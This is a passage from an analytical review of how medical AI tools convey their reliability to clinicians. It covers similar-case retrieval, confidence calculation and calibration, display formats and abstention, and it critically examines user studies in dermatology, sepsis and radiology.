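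When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy was about 25% with every display. The researchers infer that physicians fell back on their own expertise. However, physicians misdiagnosed about three-quarters of these X-rays even without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have relied on the AI too much, but their accuracy would not have changed.

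Radiologists appeared to benefit most from reference images. When the AI was right, their accuracy was about 65% with reference images, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with the heat map. Other physicians did almost equally well with reference images and heat maps. Physicians with up to ten years of experience scored slightly higher with reference images than those with more experience.

The images also seemed to help physicians who were unsure, who were right about 30% of the time with the images and 15% with the diagnosis alone. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the unsure answers may have come from different physicians and X-rays in each condition. These comparisons between groups are best treated as ideas to test in a larger study.

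### Later tests of case retrieval

Several newer studies tested retrieval of similar cases without an AI diagnosis, so they show whether the cases help doctors reach the right answer, but not whether the cases help them reject a wrong prediction.

The largest of these studies, *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025), involved 36 radiologists at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Most had little or no experience with MRI scans of the eye socket. Each read eight cases, four of them with a tool that ranked possible diagnoses by how closely their stored scans resembled the patient's. The radiologists could use Google and reference websites throughout. Accuracy was 63% without the tool and 74% with it (p = 0.049).

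Despite the average gain, accuracy fell for five of the radiologists and for nine of the 48 cases. In three of those cases it dropped from 67% to zero, but only three radiologists read each case with the tool and three without, so each drop is a difference of two correct answers. These drops could be due to chance, but Rumberger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether confusing or irrelevant matches had misled anyone.

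In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), four pathologists read 50 slides, first alone and then, a month later, with the five most similar stored slides. Their average accuracy rose from 51% to 81% in grading liver cancer and from 85% to 91% in detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Practice may explain some of this gain, because the unaided reading always came first.

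All four pathologists became more confident on both tasks, including one whose accuracy on lymph nodes fell from 92% to 88%. That drop was a single slide, but it shows that similar cases can make a doctor more confident without improving the diagnosis.

### When the neighbours mislead

Clinicians may not agree that the cases a model retrieves are similar to their patient's. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, a 2024 study of chest CT scans, one radiologist rated 76% of the retrieved scans as similar to the patient's, while another rated only 53% as similar.

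Researchers don't agree on what counts as a similar case. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) requires the same type of scan, body part and diagnosis. *Deep-learning-based 3D content-based image retrieval system on chest HRCT* instead had an engineer rate lung scans by their visible features, because physicians might also be influenced by the diagnosis they had in mind. A doctor checking a diagnosis needs to see similar-looking cases with different diagnoses, which a search for matching diagnoses would leave out.

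Poor matches can put clinicians off a useful model. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric trainee estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Seeing the model's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. When they also saw parts of training images that the model had matched to parts of the new image, the error was 14.3 days, which was not a significant further improvement.

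Six of the ten became more accurate with these comparisons and four became less accurate. One complained that the marked areas "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another lost interest and stopped looking at the model's estimates. Sonographers normally estimate age by measuring the head, so matching images by appearance was unfamiliar.

How informative a neighbour is depends on how it was labelled. The physicians who labelled the heartbeats had seen the beats before and after each one, but the model and the study participants could not. As a result, some nearly identical beats had different labels, which confused participants but also led some to ask how the data had been labelled.

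Labelling errors do little harm if they are scattered at random. If 5% of labels were wrong, about nine in ten sets of ten neighbours would contain no more than one error. But mistakes tend to cluster, because cases that are hard to label often look alike. A model trained on those labels will repeat the mistake, and the neighbours it shows will seem to confirm it. The Berlin researchers reduced this risk by storing only cases with diagnoses confirmed by tissue samples or clinical assessments. A display could also state how doctors confirmed each diagnosis.

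*Mind the gap*, a 2026 review, lists rare and complex conditions among the main uses of retrieval, but these cases are the most likely to lack close matches. How well retrieval works for them depends on whether the stored collection includes examples. When Wang and colleagues searched a collection that included confirmed examples of five groups of rare cancers, the closest slide had the right diagnosis in 97.5% of searches. If a disease is missing from the collection, the software will still return the nearest slides, all with the wrong label.

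Normal cases can be missing too. Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, used commercial lung disease software that does not cover normal scans. A radiologist who selects healthy lung by mistake can therefore get a list of diseases.

The make-up of the collection also affects how doctors should interpret the count. Suppose a collection holds equal numbers of cases of two tumour types, but one type is nine times as common as the other among the hospital's patients. If the ten nearest cases split five and five, the patient's chance of having the common type is about 90%, not 50%.

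Examining similar past cases takes time, but it can replace other searches. In the study by Böttcher and colleagues, two trainee radiologists' median time looking things up rose from 31 to 81 seconds per scan when they had to use the software, while their time reading the scan fell from 104 to 54 seconds. The total did not change significantly. They had read the same scans six weeks earlier, which may explain some of the faster reading.

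Radiologists in Berlin took 29% less time when they used only the retrieval tool, and 19% more when they used it with other references, than when they used only other references. They chose what to consult, and probably used both for harder cases. Overall, having the tool available made almost no difference to reading time.

Those radiologists would often have looked up similar cases anyway, but a doctor responding to a sepsis alert usually wouldn't, so reviewing them would be extra work. The software could open the similar cases automatically only when their labels disagree with one another, but the doctor would then be less likely to look at them when they all have the same wrong label.

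## Stating the model's confidence explicitly

Patient data, marks and similar cases leave clinicians to judge for themselves whether to trust an output. A confidence label gives them the answer, so its value depends on how the developer produced it. The developer has to calculate a confidence figure, check it against outcomes at the hospital that will use the model, and decide how to display it and whether to show low-confidence outputs at all.

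### Calculating the figure

The cheapest figure is the class probability. Suppose a model sorts breast ultrasound images into healthy tissue, benign tumours and malignant tumours. Its last layer gives each diagnosis a raw score (z), and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of diagnosis 1 = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Softmax converts a model's scores into probabilities. If the scores are 2 for benign, 1 for malignant and 0 for healthy, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the screen can show "benign, 67%". The probabilities add up to 100% whatever the input, which is why a model can be highly confident about an image unlike anything in its training data.

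A second method compares several models. Developers can train the same network several times from different random starting points (a deep ensemble), or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). They then average the estimates and calculate the spread around that average (m):

spread = √(((p₁ − m)² + (p₂ − m)² + … + (p₅ − m)²) / 5)

Five models might put one patient's sepsis risk at 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52%, and another's at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Both sets average 50%, but the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points for the first patient and 28 for the second, so the second patient's estimate deserves much less weight. Disagreement is stronger evidence that an estimate is unreliable than agreement is that it is reliable, because models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

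A third method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a percentage. For the ultrasound model, it works like this:

1. Take past patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data, say 99 of them.
2. For each patient, subtract the probability that the model gave the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means the model did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate (α), such as 10%. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − α), which is the 90th.
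4. For a new patient, show every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is no higher than that result.

If the 90th result is 0.80, the screen shows every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. The patient above would get "benign or malignant", which shows that cancer is possible, as "benign, 67%" does not. A patient with probabilities of 96%, 3% and 1% would get a single diagnosis. As long as new patients resemble the 99, the set of diagnoses shown will include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average.

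### Checking calibration at the hospital

A model calibrated on one hospital's patients may be overconfident about another's. Suppose a hospital checks which of 400 outputs from a yes-or-no classifier were correct. The figures below are invented.

| Label | Outputs | Correct | Gap | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 57 | 3 points | 57% |
| 70% | 100 | 64 | 6 points | 64% |
| 80% | 100 | 72 | 8 points | 72% |
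| 90% | 100 | 82 | 8 points | 82% |

Of the 100 outputs labelled 90% confident, 82 were correct. The 95% interval for that result is about 73% to 88%, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller check might have missed it. If the hospital had collected only 20 such outputs and 16 had been correct, the interval would have been 58% to 92%, which includes 90%.

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs with each label. Here it is (3 + 6 + 8 + 8) / 4, or about 6 points.

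The simplest correction is to print 82% wherever the model's figure is 90%. A smoother one, temperature scaling, adjusts every label with a single number (T). It converts a probability (p) into log-odds, divides by T and converts the result back:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

A label of 90% has log-odds of 2.20. Dividing by T = 1.45 gives 1.52, which converts back to a corrected label of 82%. The same T corrects the other three rows, although a single value rarely fits real data this well. The hospital should then test the new labels on different patients, and repeat the test when it buys a new scanner or starts treating a different population.

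Temperature scaling brings the confidence labels closer to the model's actual accuracy but does not improve that accuracy. It moves every probability in the table towards 50% without changing which answer has the higher probability, so the same 125 outputs are still wrong.

The check also requires outcomes for patients the model classified as healthy. If only patients with suspicious scans have biopsies, the hospital will learn very little about how often "benign, 90%" is correct.

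### Choosing a format

The same calibrated figure can appear in several forms.

| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "82% confident" | Easily mistaken for the patient's risk |
| Frequency | "Correct about 8 times out of 10" | Rounding hides small differences |
| Category | "High confidence" | Hides the cut-off, so 89% and 90% can look very different |
| Interval | "Risk 50% (35% to 65%)" | Readers may not know what the range means |
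| Colour | A darker shade for higher confidence | May clash with colours that show risk, and excludes some colour-blind users |
| Words | "Probably sepsis" | Readers attach different probabilities to the same word |

Some evidence supports stating confidence as frequencies. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and others in which frequencies helped people adjust their reliance more appropriately and reduced confirmation bias.

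Their own study, of staffing rather than patient care, shows how badly intervals can fail. They tested a scheduling tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. The tool predicted how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. In one version, a pale band around each forecast showed a 95% interval, and a button opened an explanation that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

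Participants scored about 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when identifying which days needed a schedule change. But they scored 0.38 when finding the days with the least uncertain forecast of care demand, and 0.31 when finding those with the most uncertain forecast of absences.

The band also reduced participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Many had misread the band, so some of their doubt was probably confusion rather than a reasonable response to uncertain forecasts. When the tool also compared last month's forecasts with what had happened, confidence was 4.44, not significantly different from its level with either of the other versions. The researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so the study tests whether people can read a band but not whether a real one would help them.

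### Showing the source of the uncertainty

Clinicians may care less about the size of the uncertainty than about its cause. In *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) interviewed five cardiac intensive care clinicians at a children's hospital about a model that continuously estimates the risk of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes from signals such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The model was not yet in clinical use.

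The researchers showed five participants three hand-drawn sketches of a risk score over time. One showed uncertainty as a cloud around the line, another used size, and the third used fading colour. All five at first preferred the cloud because it showed both the value and the error. But it mostly led them to talk about the score alone, whereas the sketch that used size led all of them to discuss how the score and its uncertainty were related. None of them trusted the fading colours, which reminded them of a faulty monitor.

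Harrigan and colleagues found that all five clinicians wanted to know which measurements had changed the risk and the uncertainty. The researchers had expected clinicians' trust to depend on the amount of uncertainty. Four of the clinicians said they would give a prediction less weight if they knew of a problem with the data, such as a sensor lead that had fallen off. Clinicians can't tell from a wide uncertainty band alone whether to reattach a lead or doubt the model.

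All five also said that a rising risk would prompt them to reassess the patient, however uncertain the score was. This makes sense when checking is quick and a missed cardiac arrest could be fatal. A "low confidence" label may therefore make little difference to how clinicians respond to an alert that only calls them to the bedside, but it could matter much more for a decision to operate. However, the five were only describing what they would do, and the researchers did not observe them using the model.

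SepsisLab, the prototype introduced earlier, ties its uncertainty to a cause that doctors can do something about. When laboratory results are missing, it fills the gaps with plausible random values many times over and runs the model each time. The standard deviation of the resulting risks (U) measures the uncertainty. To decide which test to recommend, the software tries 500 possible results for each missing test and calculates the average uncertainty that would remain (Uᵢ):

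expected reduction from test i = U − Uᵢ

Suppose the uncertainty is 15 percentage points. If a lactate result would reduce it to 9 on average and a white cell count to 13, lactate goes to the top of the list. Before anyone takes blood, the doctor can click on lactate to see how much the result would be expected to narrow the band.

Zhang and colleagues tested the recommendations on records from an intensive care database, scoring how well the model ranked patients by risk (1 is perfect). With every laboratory result hidden, the model scored 0.79. Restoring the 9.6% of results that the software selected raised the score to 0.89, compared with 0.90 when the model had all of them.

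In practice the guesses may be less accurate, because results are rarely missing at random. A doctor is less likely to order a lactate test for a patient who looks well, so guesses based on other patients' results could be too high. The band also covers only what is missing from the patient's record, not what was missing from the training data.

SepsisLab also has a rule for when to request more tests, based on a different measure, the entropy of the predicted risk (p):

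entropy = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is 1 when the risk is 50% and 0.47 when it is 10% or 90%. It depends only on the risk, so a patient with a true risk of 50% gets the maximum value even when no test results are missing. The spread of the simulated risks would be a better trigger, because it measures how much the missing results could change the estimate.

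Zhang and colleagues tested SepsisLab with the six clinicians they had interviewed about the existing sepsis score, in sessions of about 30 minutes. All six liked the recommendations and said they would use them, although one warned against showing too much at once. The researchers did not measure whether the band or the recommendations improved decisions. They chose the band partly because earlier research found that intervals inspire trust, though they acknowledged evidence that other formats lead to more accurate judgments of risk. Because the display was meant to convey reliability, they should have given more weight to how accurately clinicians would judge risk.

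### Withholding low-confidence outputs

A stricter response to low confidence is abstention, in which the model gives no output when its confidence falls below a set threshold. The next table shows three thresholds applied to the 400 outputs from the calibration check, using the original labels.

| Minimum label | Outputs shown | Accuracy | Wrong outputs shown | Correct outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
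| None | 400 | 69% | 125 | 0 |
| 70% | 300 | 73% | 82 | 57 |
| 80% | 200 | 77% | 46 | 121 |
| 90% | 100 | 82% | 18 | 193 |

Accuracy rises from 69% to 82% as the model answers fewer cases, but the model has not improved. At the highest threshold, clinicians judge 300 cases without its help. The model would have been correct on 193 of these (64%), so if clinicians alone would be correct on only 60%, withholding the outputs could make care worse. A developer who advertises the 82% should also state that the model answers only a quarter of cases.

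The screen has to make it obvious when the model has declined to give an estimate. If the software raises no sepsis alert because its confidence is too low, a doctor may assume that the patient's risk is low. A message such as "No estimate: lactate missing" would prevent that mistake and suggest what to do next.

### Confidence expressed by language models

Language models complicate these steps because they produce words, and a phrase such as "probably pneumonia" may not reflect a calculated probability. Developers can get a figure from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, from how much its answers vary across repeats of the same question, or by prompting it for a confidence figure. A figure obtained by prompting is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it may not match the model's accuracy. In the 2026 radiology test described earlier, many models gave wrong diagnoses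 with full confidence.

The method used to obtain a model's confidence can greatly affect how well that confidence matches its accuracy. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 on a task unrelated to medicine, in which a person described a puzzle piece and the model had to pick it out. The probabilities behind the model's actions averaged 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time, and the expected calibration error was 44 points. When the researchers separately asked the model how likely each piece was to be correct, the error fell to 15 points. Even then, a correct choice had only a 65% chance of getting a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing.

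The models rarely mentioned their doubts without being asked. They requested clarification in only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns, depending on the model.

Poelitz and colleagues then showed recorded exchanges to 210 people in five groups, who judged whether the model had picked the right piece. Only one group could see the model's choice. In the other groups, people who read the original messages accepted 78% of the wrong choices. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong choices, people accepted only 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

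The researchers knew which choices were wrong and added the doubts to those, so this result is weaker evidence for cautious wording than it looks. When they instead placed the doubts according to the model's own uncertainty, people deferred to the doubts but didn't make better decisions. Cautious language is useful only if it appears mainly in wrong answers.

A hospital can check whether a chatbot's confidence words match its accuracy by counting how often the answers that use each word are correct. Suppose 78 of 100 "definitely" answers are correct, and 75 of 100 "probably" answers. A doctor who treats "definitely" as near-certainty will often be wrong, and the choice of word is almost useless for judging reliability. The hospital could instruct the chatbot to drop both words, or print the measured accuracy beside them.

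### How clinicians responded to labels

Three studies of clinicians suggest that labels have modest and uneven effects. The largest, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), had 116 clinicians distinguish melanomas from moles on magnified skin images. They worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations and certainty as well. The table shows their average ratings in the last two phases, grouped by whether the AI was certain.

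| | AI certain | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Own confidence, certainty hidden | 7.54 | 7.47 |
| Own confidence, certainty shown | 7.82 | 7.69 |
| Trust in the AI, certainty hidden | 6.74 | 6.67 |
| Trust in the AI, certainty shown | 6.95 | 6.96 |

The results are weak evidence that showing the AI's certainty affected clinicians' confidence. When clinicians could see the AI's certainty, they were slightly more confident about the images on which the AI was certain (a difference of 0.13, p = 0.039). When they couldn't see it, the difference was 0.07, which was not significant (p = 0.32). The two differences are nearly the same, and the published analysis doesn't test one against the other.

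Clinicians trusted the AI just as much when its stated certainty was low. Their confidence rose for both groups of images in the final phase, perhaps because Chanda and colleagues also added explanations in that phase. Accuracy barely changed, from 72.3% without the explanations and stated certainty to 73.2% with them. Clinicians also agreed with 68% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, up from 63%, although that increase could be due to chance.

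In a smaller study, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2022) asked four radiologists to judge whether 200 suspicious breast lesions on cropped mammograms were benign or malignant. The radiologists saw a heat map first, then the network's diagnosis and its certainty. All four said that certainty affected their willingness to change their answer, and they reported that they would change it if the heat map was plausible and the certainty was 70% to 80%.

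Radiologists' accuracy rose from 75.0% to 77.8% when they saw the algorithm's diagnosis, its certainty and a heat map (p = 0.045), but the heat map alone produced no significant gain. Because the diagnosis and its certainty appeared together, the study can't show how much the certainty contributed. On average, each radiologist changed about 21 answers, and 64% of the changes were correct.

Jungmann and colleagues do not report how often the network was right at 70% to 80% confidence, so readers cannot judge whether that threshold is sensible. The network's published error rates imply an overall accuracy of about 73%, slightly below the radiologists'. The meaning of the label also depends on the diagnosis. If the network is calibrated, "benign, 75% certain" means a 25% chance of cancer, which is far too high to dismiss a lesion.

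The third study, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), varied both explanations and confidence scores. In 2024, 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, diagnosed breast ultrasound images online in five rounds of ten images. They worked alone in the first round and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. The third round added a percentage for each possible diagnosis, the fourth added the suspected location of the tumour, and the fifth added areas of high and low confidence within that location.

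The researchers compared images that had percentages to those that had only a diagnosis. They counted a top percentage of 90% or more as high confidence and anything less as low. The table gives the published changes.

| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, on a five-point scale | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.17) |
| Agreement, on a five-point scale | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.12) |
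| Time per image | Longer (p = 0.009) | No clear change (p = 0.82) |
| Accuracy | −8.7 points (p = 0.68) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |

Stating that the model had low confidence made clinicians slower and more sceptical, as a designer would hope. According to the abstract, high confidence "substantially increased trust", but the increase in the table is small and not significant.

The accuracy figures look wrong. The reported fall of 1.5 points at high confidence is significant but the fall of 8.7 points at low confidence is not, which is possible only if the first estimate is more than 30 times as precise as the second. For the other three outcomes, the estimates for low and high confidence are about equally precise. Swapping the two accuracy figures removes the discrepancy, so the fall at high confidence may have been 8.7 points.

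Rezaeian and colleagues attribute the fall to overreliance, which is plausible because the AI was right only about 80% of the time. But the rounds always came in the same order, and they do not report how often the AI was right when it was highly confident. The fall may instead have occurred because the images shown with percentages were harder.

Clinicians were more stressed when they saw the percentages and the tumour's location than when they saw only a diagnosis (p = 0.015). The percentages alone did not raise stress significantly, and no version changed how mentally demanding clinicians found the task.

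### Why more selective reliance may not improve decisions

Experiments with lay people help explain why a label can change reliance without improving accuracy. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave their own answer first, then chose between that answer and the model's. Some also saw a figure based on the model's confidence, which was well calibrated, showing how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

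As intended, participants who saw the label chose the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. But the label didn't make their final answers more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Participants usually agreed with the model already when its confidence was high, and their own answers were no better than the model's when its confidence was low.

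A confidence label should therefore help most when clinicians know something that the model doesn't. This is a problem for Harrigan and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their interviews, that a trustworthy model is one that is uncertain when the clinician is. Such a model would be least useful when the clinician is unsure and most needs help.

The quality of the model matters too. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 online workers identified objects in distorted photographs with help from one of three models. Some saw only the model's top answer, and others saw all 16 possible answers, with darker green for higher confidence.

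Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found that showing a model's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best model but lowered them by 23% with the worst. With the worst model, it also made people more likely to change their first answer. That model had the largest calibration error, so the researchers suspect that its confidence misled people. They could not separate the effects of poor calibration from those of poor accuracy, and the coloured display also gave people more answers to consider. Still, the result is a good reason to check a model's calibration before showing its confidence.

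### Confident and wrong

The most dangerous output is one that is both confident and wrong, because the label discourages the clinician from checking it. Calibration doesn't prevent such outputs. Of 1,000 outputs with a perfectly calibrated label of 95%, about 50 are wrong, and the label doesn't show which.

Those 50 errors may also be concentrated in one group of patients, as in this invented example.

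| Patients | Outputs labelled 95% | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant patients | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| All others | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The 95% label matches the model's accuracy across all 1,000 outputs, but it overstates accuracy by 27 points for transplant patients, who make up a tenth of the patients and account for 32 of the 50 errors. A hospital that checked only the overall accuracy would find nothing to correct. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because it would adjust every 95% output by the same amount. Abstaining below a 90% threshold wouldn't help either, because all 1,000 outputs would pass. Conformal sets have the same weakness as the label, because their guarantee is also an average over all patients.

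Checking calibration separately for each group would expose this problem, if the hospital has enough patients in the group and thinks to look at it. But even a label that is calibrated for every group can mislead a doctor who has noticed something wrong. Of the 200 sepsis alerts in the earlier example, 70% were right, but only 32% of those that visibly conflicted with the patient's data were right. A calibrated label would still show 70% on the conflicting alerts. A doctor who sees such a conflict should trust the alert much less than the label suggests.

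## Choosing between implicit cues and confidence labels

A confidence label can mislead a doctor whose patient is unlike the average. Implicit cues take time and expertise to interpret, so they can mislead a doctor who lacks either. To choose between labels and cues, a designer needs to know how well clinicians judge the same cases with different displays. Three experiments, on skin disease, sepsis and chest X-rays, come close to making that comparison.

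### Four ways to present a skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 test of four displays on 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. The results appeared as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

All participants judged 12 photographs of skin with help from an AI diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one display:

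- the diagnosis with the model's confidence
- a heat map
- three similar images, all with the same label as the AI's diagnosis
- a short explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that received the diagnosis and had to justify it

Lay people decided whether a mole was a melanoma, and the AI was right on 10 of the 12 cases. Physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and the AI was right on an average of 9.5 of the 12. The table gives the preprint's figures for the change in accuracy with AI help, in percentage points. The physicians' figures count only the diagnosis they listed first.

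| Display | Physicians, all images | Lay people, all images | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +25.8 | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model explanation | +17.7 | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Among lay people, the displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The language-model explanation came out ahead on average only because right answers outnumbered wrong ones by five to one:

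(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.7

If the AI had been right about only seven of the 12 images and people had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have fallen by about one point with either the explanation or the confidence figure. The gap between the effects of right and wrong outputs was 11.3 points wider with the explanation than with the confidence figure (p = 0.032), so the explanation made people more likely to follow the AI without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

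The physicians' results point the other way, but less clearly than they seem to. Without AI, physicians named the right condition first for only 11.5% of the photographs, and their gain of 25.8 percentage points took them to roughly 37%. The 8.1-point difference between the confidence figure and the language-model explanation could easily be due to chance. The preprint gives the p-value as 0.268 in the text and 0.205 in a supplementary table, and the 95% interval runs from a 21-point disadvantage for the explanation to a 4-point advantage. When the researchers counted all three diagnoses that physicians listed, heat maps did best.

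Zewe writes in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only the model's prediction. That is true of the averages for the first-listed diagnosis, but the experiment doesn't establish a difference between displays. The "prediction only" display also included the model's confidence, which the preprint mentions only when describing that display. If the other three displays left it out, each removed a confidence label and added a cue, so nobody can tell which change mattered.

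### Did the physicians resist wrong diagnoses?

Physicians' accuracy barely changed on images that the AI got wrong, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to the AI's errors. But physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on these images, so their accuracy had little room to fall and would hardly show overreliance. The 2024 experiment with reference images for chest X-rays had the same problem.

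The preprint's supplement instead reports that physicians' accuracy dropped when the AI was wrong, citing a coefficient of −35 points. But that coefficient is the change in accuracy when the AI was wrong minus the change when it was right. It would be the same if accuracy rose by about 35 points when the AI was right and didn't change when it was wrong, so it isn't evidence of a drop.

The researchers also counted participants as "deferential" if they never gave a correct final answer when the AI was wrong. This measure works reasonably well for lay people, who were right about 70% of the time without help, so only about 9% of them would have missed both of the AI's errors by chance. It works badly for the physicians, because most of them could count as deferential even if they ignored the AI. A physician who did so and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing two images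 that the AI got wrong, and a 69% chance of missing three.

This also weakens a finding the researchers emphasise, that deferential participants did worse before they saw the AI. The group's definition makes people with little skill more likely to fall into it. The clinicians who most need help are plausibly the easiest to mislead, but a better test would count how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

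The size of the physicians' gain depends on which images they saw. The researchers chose photographs so that the model would be right about 79% of the time. On its own test images, the model's average accuracy across the four main diseases was 48%. If the gain came entirely from correct outputs, a model that was right 48% of the time would have raised the physicians' accuracy by about 16 points with the confidence display, instead of 26.

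### Fixed explanations and interactive ones for sepsis

The physicians in the skin experiment couldn't query the model. *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) tested whether it helps to let clinicians do so. Between April and June 2025, 17 clinicians used SepsisVision, a sepsis prediction system: six physicians, seven nurses or paramedics, and four people with other healthcare jobs.

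An "explanatory" display listed the factors that had most influenced the prediction, with a written interpretation. An "exploratory" display let clinicians examine the model in several ways. Each clinician used each display for three patients. One of the three predictions was wrong, either a false alarm or a missed case of sepsis.

| | Explanatory | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 85.9 | 71.3 |
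| Accuracy after seeing the AI | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Resisted the wrong prediction, all clinicians | 65% | 47% |
| Resisted it, experienced in intensive care | 86% | 86% |
| Resisted it, less experienced | 50% | 20% |

Clinicians finished faster with the explanatory display and found it less work than the exploratory one. Accuracy differed by only one answer out of the 51 given with each display, as 17 people each judged three patients. With both displays, clinicians moved towards the AI's prediction whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy fell most, by 40 percentage points, when clinicians used the exploratory display and the AI raised a false alarm.

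The split by experience is the most interesting result, but it comes from very few clinicians. The percentages fit seven experienced clinicians and ten less experienced ones. If those counts are right, the fall from 50% to 20% means that five of the ten less experienced clinicians resisted the error with one display and two with the other. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, but it agrees with the heartbeat study, in which students often didn't know what to test with an interactive editor.

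Clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.67 after they saw the AI on the exploratory display, without a matching gain in accuracy. Inspecting a model takes effort, and people may mistake that effort for a thorough check.

### How radiologists weighed an AI probability

*Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, a 2023 working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, studied how radiologists combine an AI's estimate with their own. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, describes 227 radiologists and 324 X-rays across three versions of the experiment. In one version, 159 radiologists each read 60 X-rays, 15 under each of the four combinations of AI and history.

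The AI probabilities did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises the economists' explanation that radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment and failed to account for the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

An invented example shows how the two mistakes work. Suppose that one X-ray in five shows an abnormality, so the odds before anyone looks are 1 to 4. After reading the image, a radiologist puts the chance at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Her reading has multiplied the odds by four. The AI also gives 50%. If she and the AI had used completely separate evidence, she should multiply the odds by four again:

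1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, which is a chance of 80%

But if she and the AI both reacted to the same shadow on the lung, the AI's result gives her no new information, and the chance is still 50%. A radiologist who ignores this overlap will be much too confident.

Now suppose the AI gives a chance of only 6%, which divides the starting odds by about four. If its evidence is separate from hers and equally good, the two readings cancel out:

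1/4 × 4 × 1/4 = 1/4, which is a chance of 20%

If the radiologist gives the AI only half the weight it deserves, she replaces the last 1/4 with its square root, 1/2, and arrives at 33%. She stays too close to her first impression, so she is too easily reassured when the AI agrees with her and too slow to change her mind when it doesn't.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* also reports a reanalysis of the radiologists' data and a new experiment. People in both experiments moved towards the AI's advice but kept giving weight to their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate.

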